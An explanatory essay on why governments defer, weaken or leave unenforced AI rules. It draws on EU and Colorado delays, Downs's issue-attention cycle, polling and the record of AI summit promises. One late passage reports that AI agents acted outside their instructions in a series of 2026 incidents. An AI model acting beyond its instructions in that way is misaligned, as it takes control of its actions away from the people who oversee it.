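# Why governments may put off AI regulation indefinitely, and what could hold them to their commitments

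## What deferral means and why some expect it to become permanent

Deferral means postponing a binding rule. A government can defer by moving a rule's start date, by never bringing a bill to a vote, or by making a rule depend on a condition that nobody meets. Since 2023, governments on every inhabited continent have signed statements that call advanced AI dangerous. Several later promised laws, and some passed them. But governments then postponed start dates, bills sat without a vote, and legislators removed duties from statutes before anyone had to comply with them. Some researchers and commentators think the delays will continue until rules come too late to matter, or that the rules will never come at all.

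The worry is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A law that listed particular models would soon be out of date, because the leading models of 2023 are far behind those of 2026. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses roughly this definition. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it at the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. It warns that people may misuse a model on purpose, or that a model may act in ways its developers did not intend and cannot control. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation, and wrote of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

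The signatories did not bind anyone. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, with no penalty for a company or country that does neither. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can break with some damage to its reputation at most. The two are easy to confuse because they can have the same content. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, outside oversight of their AI systems. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the announcement, pointed out that the companies had not said who would do the auditing or hold them to account. The same audit would be a binding rule if a statute required it, named an auditor and set a fine.

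### Weakened, replaced or unenforced rules

Deferring a rule postpones when it applies, while weakening it reduces what it requires. The European Union did both in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation deferred the duties on many "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also weakened a duty on AI literacy without changing its date. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A deferred duty takes effect in full if the new date holds, but legislators must vote again to restore a weakened one.

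A government can also accept a promise from companies where it might have written a law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the results. Some of them were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The signatories allowed for later legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". When companies made the 2023 promises, the administration likewise said it intended to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to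 *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, a catalogue of AI governance documents. It is hard to establish whether such a promise displaces a law, because that requires knowing what the government would have done without it.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is in force but has done little, which is the opposite problem to deferral. Local Law 144 bars employers from using these tools unless someone has audited them for bias and candidates have been notified. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law was enacted in 2021 and took effect in January 2023, and enforcement began in July 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller audited the department's work and judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).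 The auditors found problems in how the department handled complaints and errors in its compliance reviews.

The categories are distinct, but one can lead to another. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* recounts that lawmakers failed twice to amend it in 2025 and agreed on a later starting date instead. They succeeded in 2026. The revised law drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, imposes only disclosure duties, and starts even later. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the change as a repeal of "significant portions" of the original. The first delay kept the law out of force long enough for its critics to rewrite it. Neither the Colorado law nor the New York one deals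 with frontier AI, but both were passed long enough ago to have a track record.

### What "indefinitely" can mean

In some legislatures, a bill that is "postponed indefinitely" has been killed in committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase for three bills that would have limited police access to identifying data. The worry about AI rules concerns a less clear-cut case, in which a rule is officially still coming.

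Deferral may have no end date. In mid-September 2026, the US Congress had no timetable for voting on any of the three AI bills under discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), reports that a new British government pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Open-ended deferral also carries the least political risk, because nobody has to vote against a bill that never reaches a vote.

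A government can also keep moving the date. Colorado postponed its AI law from 1 February 2026 to 30 June, and then to 1 January 2027. Each delay was about six months or less and looks modest alone. Only a series of postponements can show that a delay is indefinite.

The third possibility is a condition that nobody ever meets, and the best example comes from outside AI. The British Parliament passed the *Easter Act 1928* to give Easter a more predictable date, but the Act takes effect only when the government makes an order and both Houses approve it. Ministers must first have "regard" to any official opinion from the churches. In 1946 a member asked the Home Secretary to bring the Act into force. According to Hansard (1946), the record of parliamentary debates, the government refused because the churches had reached no general agreement. The Act is still not in force. Parliament had asked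 ministers only to consider the churches' views, but ministers treated the churches' agreement as a requirement, which is far harder to meet.

A deferral is more likely to become permanent when its end depends on a vague condition. In November 2025, the European Commission first proposed delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk duties until supporting standards were ready, but Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that there was no clear test of readiness. The proposal also set latest possible start dates, which Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* describes as a guard against indefinite delay. Legislators kept these dates in the final law but dropped the condition.

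### The argument in four steps

Wilkinson and colleagues write that if the world waits for perfect alignment between states, or for voluntary restraint, AI governance "will arrive too late – if at all". Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay from when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, reaches a similar place: those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Neither lays out a full argument for permanent delay, but one can assemble it from claims that recur in this literature:

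1. Public and political concern about AI comes in bursts.
2. The costs of a rule fall now and its benefits later.
3. Each government would rather that others went first.
4. So every date for starting looks like the wrong one, and the date moves again.

The first claim matters because a law usually takes longer to write and pass than a scare takes to fade. The G7, a group of rich democracies, drew up a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023 and was still discussing risks in 2024. Its 2025 statement dealt almost entirely with benefits, and Lawfare describes the same shift at that year's AI summit in Paris. Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) calls regulation a "Lagging Brake": people see harm, demand oversight and eventually get it, but harms surface slowly and lobbying grows with investment. The claim would be weaker if concern stayed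 steady between incidents, or if incidents became so frequent that the bursts of concern ran together, which is plausible in 2026. The Takshashila paper gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws on its own pushed governments to consider oversight before release.

The EU's legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because they saw a risk of "a significant increase in implementation costs". A company pays for compliance in the year a rule starts. The person whom the rule saves from harm, perhaps years later, will probably never know it, and so won't thank the politician who voted for it. Rules with quick and visible benefits would be evidence against the second step, and the same EU regulation contains one, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those harms already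 have victims, so the second step seems to hold best for rules against rare disasters that have not happened yet, which include much of what governments said they feared at Bletchley.

The third step has the most support in what governments say and do. Just Security describes states as afraid of driving innovation elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, that China cannot accept inspections that would expose the inner workings of its models, and that smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. When asked in September 2026 about cooperating with China, Trump replied, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Some governments do regulate first, however. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* questions whether being first is always best, but notes that governments hope an early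 framework will give them leverage over other governments' frameworks. According to eTrade for all, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and threatened to cut funding to states that kept them, and New York signed its own law eight days later. The third step would no longer hold if more governments regulated first and kept their industries.

The fourth step is inferred from the other three and is the weakest. It relies on a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. This implies that every start date will meet resistance, but not that the resistance will always succeed. A rule has to overcome it only once, because after the rule takes effect, opponents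 need votes and time to repeal it, and companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from repeal. Colorado's law didn't have this protection because it never took effect.

The clearest evidence against the fourth step is therefore a government keeping a deadline despite pressure to delay it. The EU is a partial example. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the 2026 changes did not alter the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied. Repeated delays for changing reasons would be evidence for the step. If a government postpones a rule because technical standards are missing, then postpones it again once the standards exist, missing standards were probably not the whole reason.

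Deferral may not be strictly permanent. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a crisis could break the deadlock, and the Just Security essay ends with the same point. They predict delay until a disaster, which has much the same effect as permanent delay when the rule is meant to prevent that disaster.

### Two other readings of the same record

One reading is that delay is prudent while people understand the technology poorly. In Down To Earth's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, Florence G'sell, a law professor who wrote a report on governing generative AI, calls regulation "both urgently needed and unpredictable" and warns that it may backfire if done badly. Even the definitions are unsettled. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had to revise its definition of an AI system in 2023. The Just Security essay, though pessimistic, concedes that the fears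 may be overblown. On this reading, Colorado's lawmakers were fixing a flawed law before it could do damage.

The case for deferral depends on governments using the time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU's AI Act regulates too much, yet she calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought itself more time. People who want lighter rules can object to a delay that governments don't use as much as people who want strict rules.

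The other reading is that rules are arriving, but unevenly. The EU's duties on general-purpose models and New York's law are real, and the AGORA catalogue holds more than 950 documents, according to *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*. But that total mixes promises with law, because AGORA counts the 2023 company promises as a document "enacted" by the private sector. The same article cites Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, who holds that the best measures of a rule's success track the problem it was meant to solve. New York City's hiring law would add to any count of statutes, but the comptroller's audit gives little reason to think it has had much effect.

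Still, governments have taken some action. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) relates one participant's complaint that five years of talks had produced no consensus on a governance model, but countries can pass laws without that consensus. The harder question is whether governments are adopting binding rules for catastrophic risks in particular. In the United States, home to many of the leading developers, Congress had proposals but no frontier AI law in late November 2026, according to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting.

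### Dates to keep in mind

- November 2023: Bletchley summit
- May 2024: Seoul summit; Colorado's AI law
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force
- February 2025: Paris summit
- November 2025: the European Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties
- December 2025: Trump's order against state AI laws; New York's law
- February 2026: New Delhi summit
- May 2026: Colorado's second delay
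- July 2026: the EU's delay becomes law
- September 2026: White House accord
- December 2026: the EU's first postponed high-risk duties are a year away

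## How political attention to a danger rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that most major domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle". A problem suddenly gains public attention, holds it for a short time, and then loses it while still largely unsolved. His example was pollution. Americans had become alarmed about it within a few years, much faster than the air or water had changed. If concern about AI follows the same course, governments have only a short time in which voters will reward them for acting.

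### The five stages

Downs thought that the stages vary in length but almost always come in this order:

1. A bad condition exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event, such as the American city riots of 1965–67, alarms the public. People also become confident that the country can fix the problem soon, partly because American politicians are under pressure to say that every problem has a solution.
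3. People learn what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money and, worse, large groups would have to give something up. Much of the smog of the time came from cars that millions of people wanted to go on driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored. By then another problem is usually entering its own period of alarm.
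5. The problem drifts into a limbo of low attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm usually survive.

The first years of AI policy seem to fit Downs's five stages well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later the governments at Bletchley were alarmed but confident that they could manage the danger together. Arguments about the cost of compliance followed, and by 2025 the Paris summit was mostly about opportunity. But the stages have no fixed length, so one can fit almost any rise and fall of interest to them afterwards. Downs's conditions for which problems fade are easier to check.

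### Whether AI danger is the kind of problem that fades

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally share three features to some degree. Most people do not suffer much from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting.

Downs's rule of thumb was that the people suffering from a problem usually made up less than 15% of the population, too few to keep everyone else's attention. An AI catastrophe that has not happened has no sufferers, so it meets this condition in an extreme form. Unemployment caused by AI is different. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This figure measures fear of technology in general,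 not actual job losses, but people remember a threat to their own wages more easily than a threat to humanity.

The condition about powerful beneficiaries fits AI well. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. They also report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Ordinary users benefit too, much as Downs's drivers did, and may not want slower or more restricted products. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and the public knows some of them by name, which helps keep attention from fading. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs, notes that people find it easier to press for change when they can blame a small group, as they blame fossil fuel companies for climate change.

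AI does not fit Downs's condition about excitement well. He held that a problem has to stay dramatic to keep the public's interest, because many people follow the news partly as entertainment. News crews leave when a riot ends, but AI companies release new models every few months, and journalists cover each release.

But news coverage of AI may not be about its dangers. A report that a new model can find flaws in software may alarm one reader and persuade another to buy a subscription. Plant biotechnology was also often in the news. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) treats control over how much attention an issue gets and control over how people frame it as two sources of power that affect who ends up making the decision. If most AI stories are about jobs, share prices or competition with China, AI can stay on the front page for years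 while interest in catastrophic risk fades much as Downs described.

Downs's cycle also fits AI poorly in a second, more worrying way. He thought conditions had usually improved a great deal by the time the public noticed a problem, so fading interest did less damage than it might have. With AI the order is probably reversed. The alarm of 2023 was about models much weaker than those of 2026, and the danger may well keep growing if concern fades. That growth could also revive concern, since each new ability gives people a fresh reason for alarm. On balance, AI seems more likely to go through the cycle several times than once.

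### What a burst of concern leaves behind

Downs based his cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in government records. Using the official manual of the US federal government, they counted 2,071 times that the government created, abolished or replaced an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these changes by policy area and decade, then compared the totals with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, which it had asked in 79 polls since 1935.

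Government activity came in waves. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental organisations happened in the 1970s and early 1980s, and none happened before the 1960s. In seven of the twelve policy areas that the Gallup answers covered, government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four, activity peaked a decade later, and in social welfare it peaked before concern did. The match is looser when only new organisations are counted. Their creation peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, a decade later in four and a decade earlier in three.

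Activity also remained higher after the peak decade than before it, by an average of 66% in the areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison. Downs had expected this. He pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency from the 1960s "War on Poverty" that was still running after poverty had dropped out of the headlines, though with far too little money to reduce poverty decisively.

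The finding is only partly encouraging for AI policy. The data are grouped by decade, so an agency that opens eight years after a scare can count as a prompt response. Peters and Hogwood also counted organisations rather than legal duties, and they concede that a government can reorganise its offices without changing any policy. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, and it still exists as the AI Security Institute. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, however, public bodies in this field largely depend on what developers report about themselves or on voluntary agreements for access to models. The burst of concern in 2023 produced a lasting institution, as one would expect from the American record, but no binding rule.

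John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered a reason why some bursts of attention produce laws and others don't. He described three processes that run mostly separately. Officials come to see certain conditions as problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians want. A law can pass during the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who have spent years on a proposal have to be ready when the window opens. Kingdon's account adds to Downs's the importance of having a proposal ready. At Bletchley the governments recognised a problem and had a good deal of will, but the text they had ready was a non-binding declaration.

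Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, studied policy over longer periods, often about fifty years. They found long stretches of small adjustments broken by sudden large changes, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once and leave the others to specialists, so pressure for change can build for years before a subject gets their attention. A few years without a frontier AI law are therefore weak evidence that no law will ever come. But their work does not imply that the change will come before the harm it is meant to prevent.

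### Concern and priority in the polls

Later polling on pollution, Downs's own example, showed that public support for dealing with a problem can outlast attention to it. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviews a decade of surveys and finds that people had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but they still supported environmental protection.

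American opinion on AI in 2026 had a similar split, although nobody can yet say whether AI is moving up or down the list. The figures below come from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports most of the figures, and *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports the one on Congress.

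| What people told the pollster | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI guardrails are important | 91% | Quinnipiac |
| They support independent safety standards even if these slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac |
| New AI laws should be a high priority for the next Congress (registered voters) | about 40% | AP-NORC |
| AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | AP-NORC |

In the same AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy among their most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. About eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make living costs one of its highest priorities, and seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war. AI laws ranked level with investigating the Trump administration and ahead of ending military aid to Israel. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) similarly lists the economy,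 health care and the Iran war as voters' leading concerns.

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that guardrails are important, but when they vote, they may have to choose between a candidate who is better on AI and one who is better on rent. So a politician who puts off an AI law disappoints almost everyone a little, but at most about a third of the public enough to affect their vote. Even that third is probably an overestimate, because it includes people whose main worry is jobs or deepfakes, and perhaps some who want fewer rules.

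Still, 40% is a high figure for a technology law during a war and a squeeze on household budgets. More urgent problems, rather than boredom, seem to have drawn these voters' attention away from AI. Downs described this kind of competition too, and it can ease when a war ends or prices settle. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues called AI "a peripheral concern to decision-makers" but expected that to change within two years.

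Attention may return in a form that does little to prevent catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". People who live near a data centre may worry about their electricity bills. Downs noted that parts of a faded problem can become attached to the problem that replaced it. If AI lasts as an issue about power supply and employment, legislators can respond with planning rules and retraining schemes without ever addressing frontier models.

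### When other needs come first

Competition for attention is harsher in countries with fewer resources. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated by hand how much weight each document gave to economic development and to safety, among other things.

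All fourteen strategies got the top rating for development. On safety, only those of Nigeria and Morocco were rated high, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania were rated low. When governments discussed risks, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, biased software, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained discussion of the concentration of power or risks from increasingly capable frontier models.

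Iluobe and Selvan think poverty only partly explains why some governments pay little attention to the dangers of AI. A government short of schools and hospitals cannot spend much time on distant dangers, and the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not even be talking about AI while people there lack electricity. But several of the harms are already present, including attempts to influence elections, and large technology companies help decide which subjects governments treat as urgent. Iluobe and Selvan's ratings also give reason to doubt that poverty is the full explanation, since Nigeria's strategy scores high on safety and Egypt's scores low, even though Nigeria is poorer.

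Some risks compete for political attention better than others. Iluobe and Selvan observe that disinformation and privacy violations create political pressure at home because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation; loss of control over advanced AI has neither advantage.

Ethiopia also shows that a government's safety rating can depend on which material is studied. Its written strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches rate low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". A speech has to put one thing first, so it has less room for risk than a strategy, which can give it a chapter. The study covers only what governments said in public, so it can't establish what officials did afterwards, and it includes only speeches from occasions devoted to AI. The governments it covers are also Africa's most engaged, since most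 countries on the continent have no AI strategy.

### Whether rules need a crisis

If AI stays in the middle of the list of priorities in ordinary times, perhaps only a disaster can move it to the top. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this view. They use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm, holds people's attention and breaks down resistance to change. The opportunity for change is short because attention moves on and opponents regroup. They compared three crises to learn what determines whether a crisis leads to change.

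Their main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Assets lost more than $2 trillion in value, and banks were failing in all the major economies at the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Officials understood how losses spread from one bank to another. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a forum of large economies, already existed and could act fast. Afterwards the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch over the system. Some of the new rules rely on a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that brings a duty into force without a new political decision. For example, a bank that scores above a set level of importance automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

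WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies as a result. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

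Wilkinson and colleagues judge that COVID-19 left few or no lasting international arrangements for threats of this kind, though given its scale it should have produced more than either of the others. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from about 19 million to 36 million. But governments disputed the virus's origin, experts became partisan figures, countries competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

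They conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions were all present: harm that hit all the major powers alike, existing institutions, agreement about what was happening, and a body with the authority to decide. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish four conditions, especially when the conditions were drawn from those same cases. COVID-19 also hit every major power, so shared harm is not enough by itself.

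A comparison of crises also cannot show that rules require one. Wilkinson and colleagues mention an exception, the 2016 agreement to phase down a family of refrigerant gases, in which governments drew on a text drafted years earlier. The EU's AI Act and New York's law also passed without an AI catastrophe. A crisis seems to matter more for agreements between rivals than for the laws of a single country.

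An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail, so the cause might stay in dispute for months. If the model were Chinese, American politicians could treat the disaster as proof of Chinese recklessness, and Chinese politicians could just as easily do the same if the model were American. Anyone who counts on a crisis to bring good rules is assuming that its cause will be clear and that countries won't use it to blame each other.

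### After the crisis

Strong laws passed after a disaster may not stay strong. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, made this argument about Dodd-Frank in 2012, describing a "regulatory sine curve" in which oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as the markets recover. Banks are always organised because they are few and have a great deal at stake, while investors are numerous, lose only a little each from weak rules, and organise only when they are angry. Once the law has passed, agencies write the detailed rules with few voters watching, and banks can press them for exemptions and delays or ask Congress to cut the regulator's budget.

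Later events fit his account. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically came under Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had a little over $200 billion. Wilkinson and colleagues are still right that the Financial Stability Board and the G20's role have lasted almost twenty years, but a body can survive while the rules around it get weaker. Peters and Hogwood's data would show only that the body survived.

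Coffee concluded that reformers should pass as much as they can while the public is still angry. His critics reply that legislators in a hurry write bad laws, and some critics want such laws to expire unless legislators renew them. But an expiry date would help the industry most, since the renewal vote would probably come after the public had stopped paying attention. AI rules can be loosened even earlier than financial rules, as happened when Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law before it had applied to anyone.

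Pandemic funding has the same weakness, and public health specialists speak of a cycle of panic and neglect. After COVID-19, the World Health Organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but according to Wilkinson and colleagues, its provisions on sustainable financing for preparedness are either non-binding or missing. Preparedness costs money every year, even when there is no outbreak, and a minister who cuts the budget will probably have left office before anyone notices the difference. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities is a similar expense.

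### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their instructions. These were real examples of something governments had warned about at Bletchley, but they fit the definition of a focusing event poorly. Focusing events are rare and concentrate harm, whereas these incidents were numerous and none did damage on the scale of WannaCry or the financial crisis. People also learned of many of them from a company's own report, which is a less dramatic story than a hospital turning patients away.

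The polls show little sign that the incidents had a large effect. Since 91% of Americans already call guardrails important, an incident could hardly raise support, so any effect would have to appear in how people rank AI against other issues. In October AI still ranked far behind health care and the war, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law that year. The incidents may still have had some effect, because without them the share of people who counted AI among their main voting issues might have been 20% instead of 35%. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after a disclosure. Gallup has tracked job fears over time, but workers may worry more about being replaced by an AI that follows instructions than about one that doesn't.

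A steady run of small incidents could keep the danger in the news, much as new releases keep AI products there. But if Downs was right that the public gets bored with problems, people may get used to reports of misbehaving agents and could then mistake a serious warning for another minor incident.

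## What happens to promises between AI summits

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and the next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. So far, ministers have seldom had to account to each other at these meetings for what they have done about their earlier promises. If they had to, regular summits could hold governments to their promises after the public has lost interest.

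### The four summits compared

The attendance figures below come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The count of Paris signatories comes from *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), and the New Delhi count from *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

| Summit | Attendance | Who signed | Promises on safety | What became of them |
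|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | About 100 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | To cooperate on frontier AI risks; a shared scientific report | The report still appears |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers in person | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | To propose thresholds for severe risks; companies to publish safety frameworks | No thresholds at Paris; 12 of 20 companies published |
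| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or Britain | Little | Little to follow up |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | Over 90 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary steps, such as studying how people really use AI | Nobody has to report on them |

As the summits grew, governments promised less on safety. They made their most concrete promises at Seoul, where the group was small. China is not among the signatories listed in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, or in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries agreed to work on thresholds for what counts as severe risk. One example was a model's ability to help someone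 build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Independent reported that the ministers aimed to have proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in France.

The French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the first two summits, according to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, and instead promoted open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion. The Paris statement set no thresholds for severe risk. By then Britain and the United States had also changed governments, so some of the people who had made the promise in Seoul were out of office when it was due.

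The wider agenda had some merit. Before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the research centre GovAI, noted that it could bring in emerging AI powers such as India and make room for questions about who benefits from AI. GovAI also warned that it might dilute the work on safety. Both predictions came true. India hosted the next summit, and more than 90 countries signed its declaration, which Hickok and colleagues describe as concerned with sovereignty, access to computing and locally relevant innovation.

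### How a promise loses its owner

Nobody decided to drop the Seoul thresholds. The way governments organise the summits made it easy for the promise to lapse without a decision.

The host has most of the control over a summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes an ad hoc process for choosing hosts, each of whom can shape the event around its own industry and political priorities. When France hosted, it had a national AI company, Mistral, to promote. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France had already joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models. Any host puts money and its leader's prestige into the event, and will get more credit for a new initiative than for reviewing what other countries promised at an earlier summit.

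The summits also have no permanent secretariat, which Velasco and colleagues suggest could track commitments and follow up between meetings. Without one, each summit's organisers hand over to a new team in another country, sometimes at short notice. Hickok and colleagues point out that Switzerland's role as the 2027 host was confirmed only in New Delhi, sixteen months before the Geneva meeting.

Finally, no government has to report on whether it kept the promises it made at the last summit. A minister who did nothing about thresholds after the Seoul summit never had to say so or explain why.

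ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the summits as having become a more structured, recurring process. But a July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues) found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. To help fill this gap after the New Delhi summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI committed in *Building Momentum* to tracking what governments and companies had promised at all four summits. It can publish a list of those promises but has no power to make governments answer for them.

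The loose format has an advantage too. Velasco and colleagues think it won the series its early political support, because leaders will put more into an event they can shape. They warn that too many rules could keep countries away. If a secretariat had insisted on reviewing the Seoul promises, fewer governments might have come to New Delhi.

The signs are mixed on whether the Geneva summit will follow up on earlier promises. Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, writes in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that it will build on the outcomes of the previous four summits. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, summarises a roundtable and 52 written submissions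 on what the summit should do. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and the organisers recommended a credible follow-up mechanism.

But the contributors mostly wanted to follow up on other subjects, notably independent digital infrastructure and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights, especially in war and surveillance. Some asked for common approaches to safety evaluation, but severe risks from frontier models were not a main theme. The Geneva summit could therefore lead to much better follow-through on promises without any progress on the Seoul thresholds.

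### The G7 as a longer series

Four AI summits may be too few to show a pattern. The G7 has a longer record and a similar design, with a presidency that rotates each year and no permanent secretariat. Kirton, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, counted the AI commitments leaders made at each G7 summit.

| Year | Host | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Canada | 24 |
| 2019 | France | 1 |
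| 2020 | United States | 0 |
| 2021 | Britain | 1 |
| 2022 | Germany | 0 |
| 2023 | Japan | 6 |
| 2024 | Italy | 25 |
| 2025 | Canada | 47 |

(Kirton also gives a total of 70 for 2025, which adds 21 commitments on quantum technology and two from the chair's summary.)

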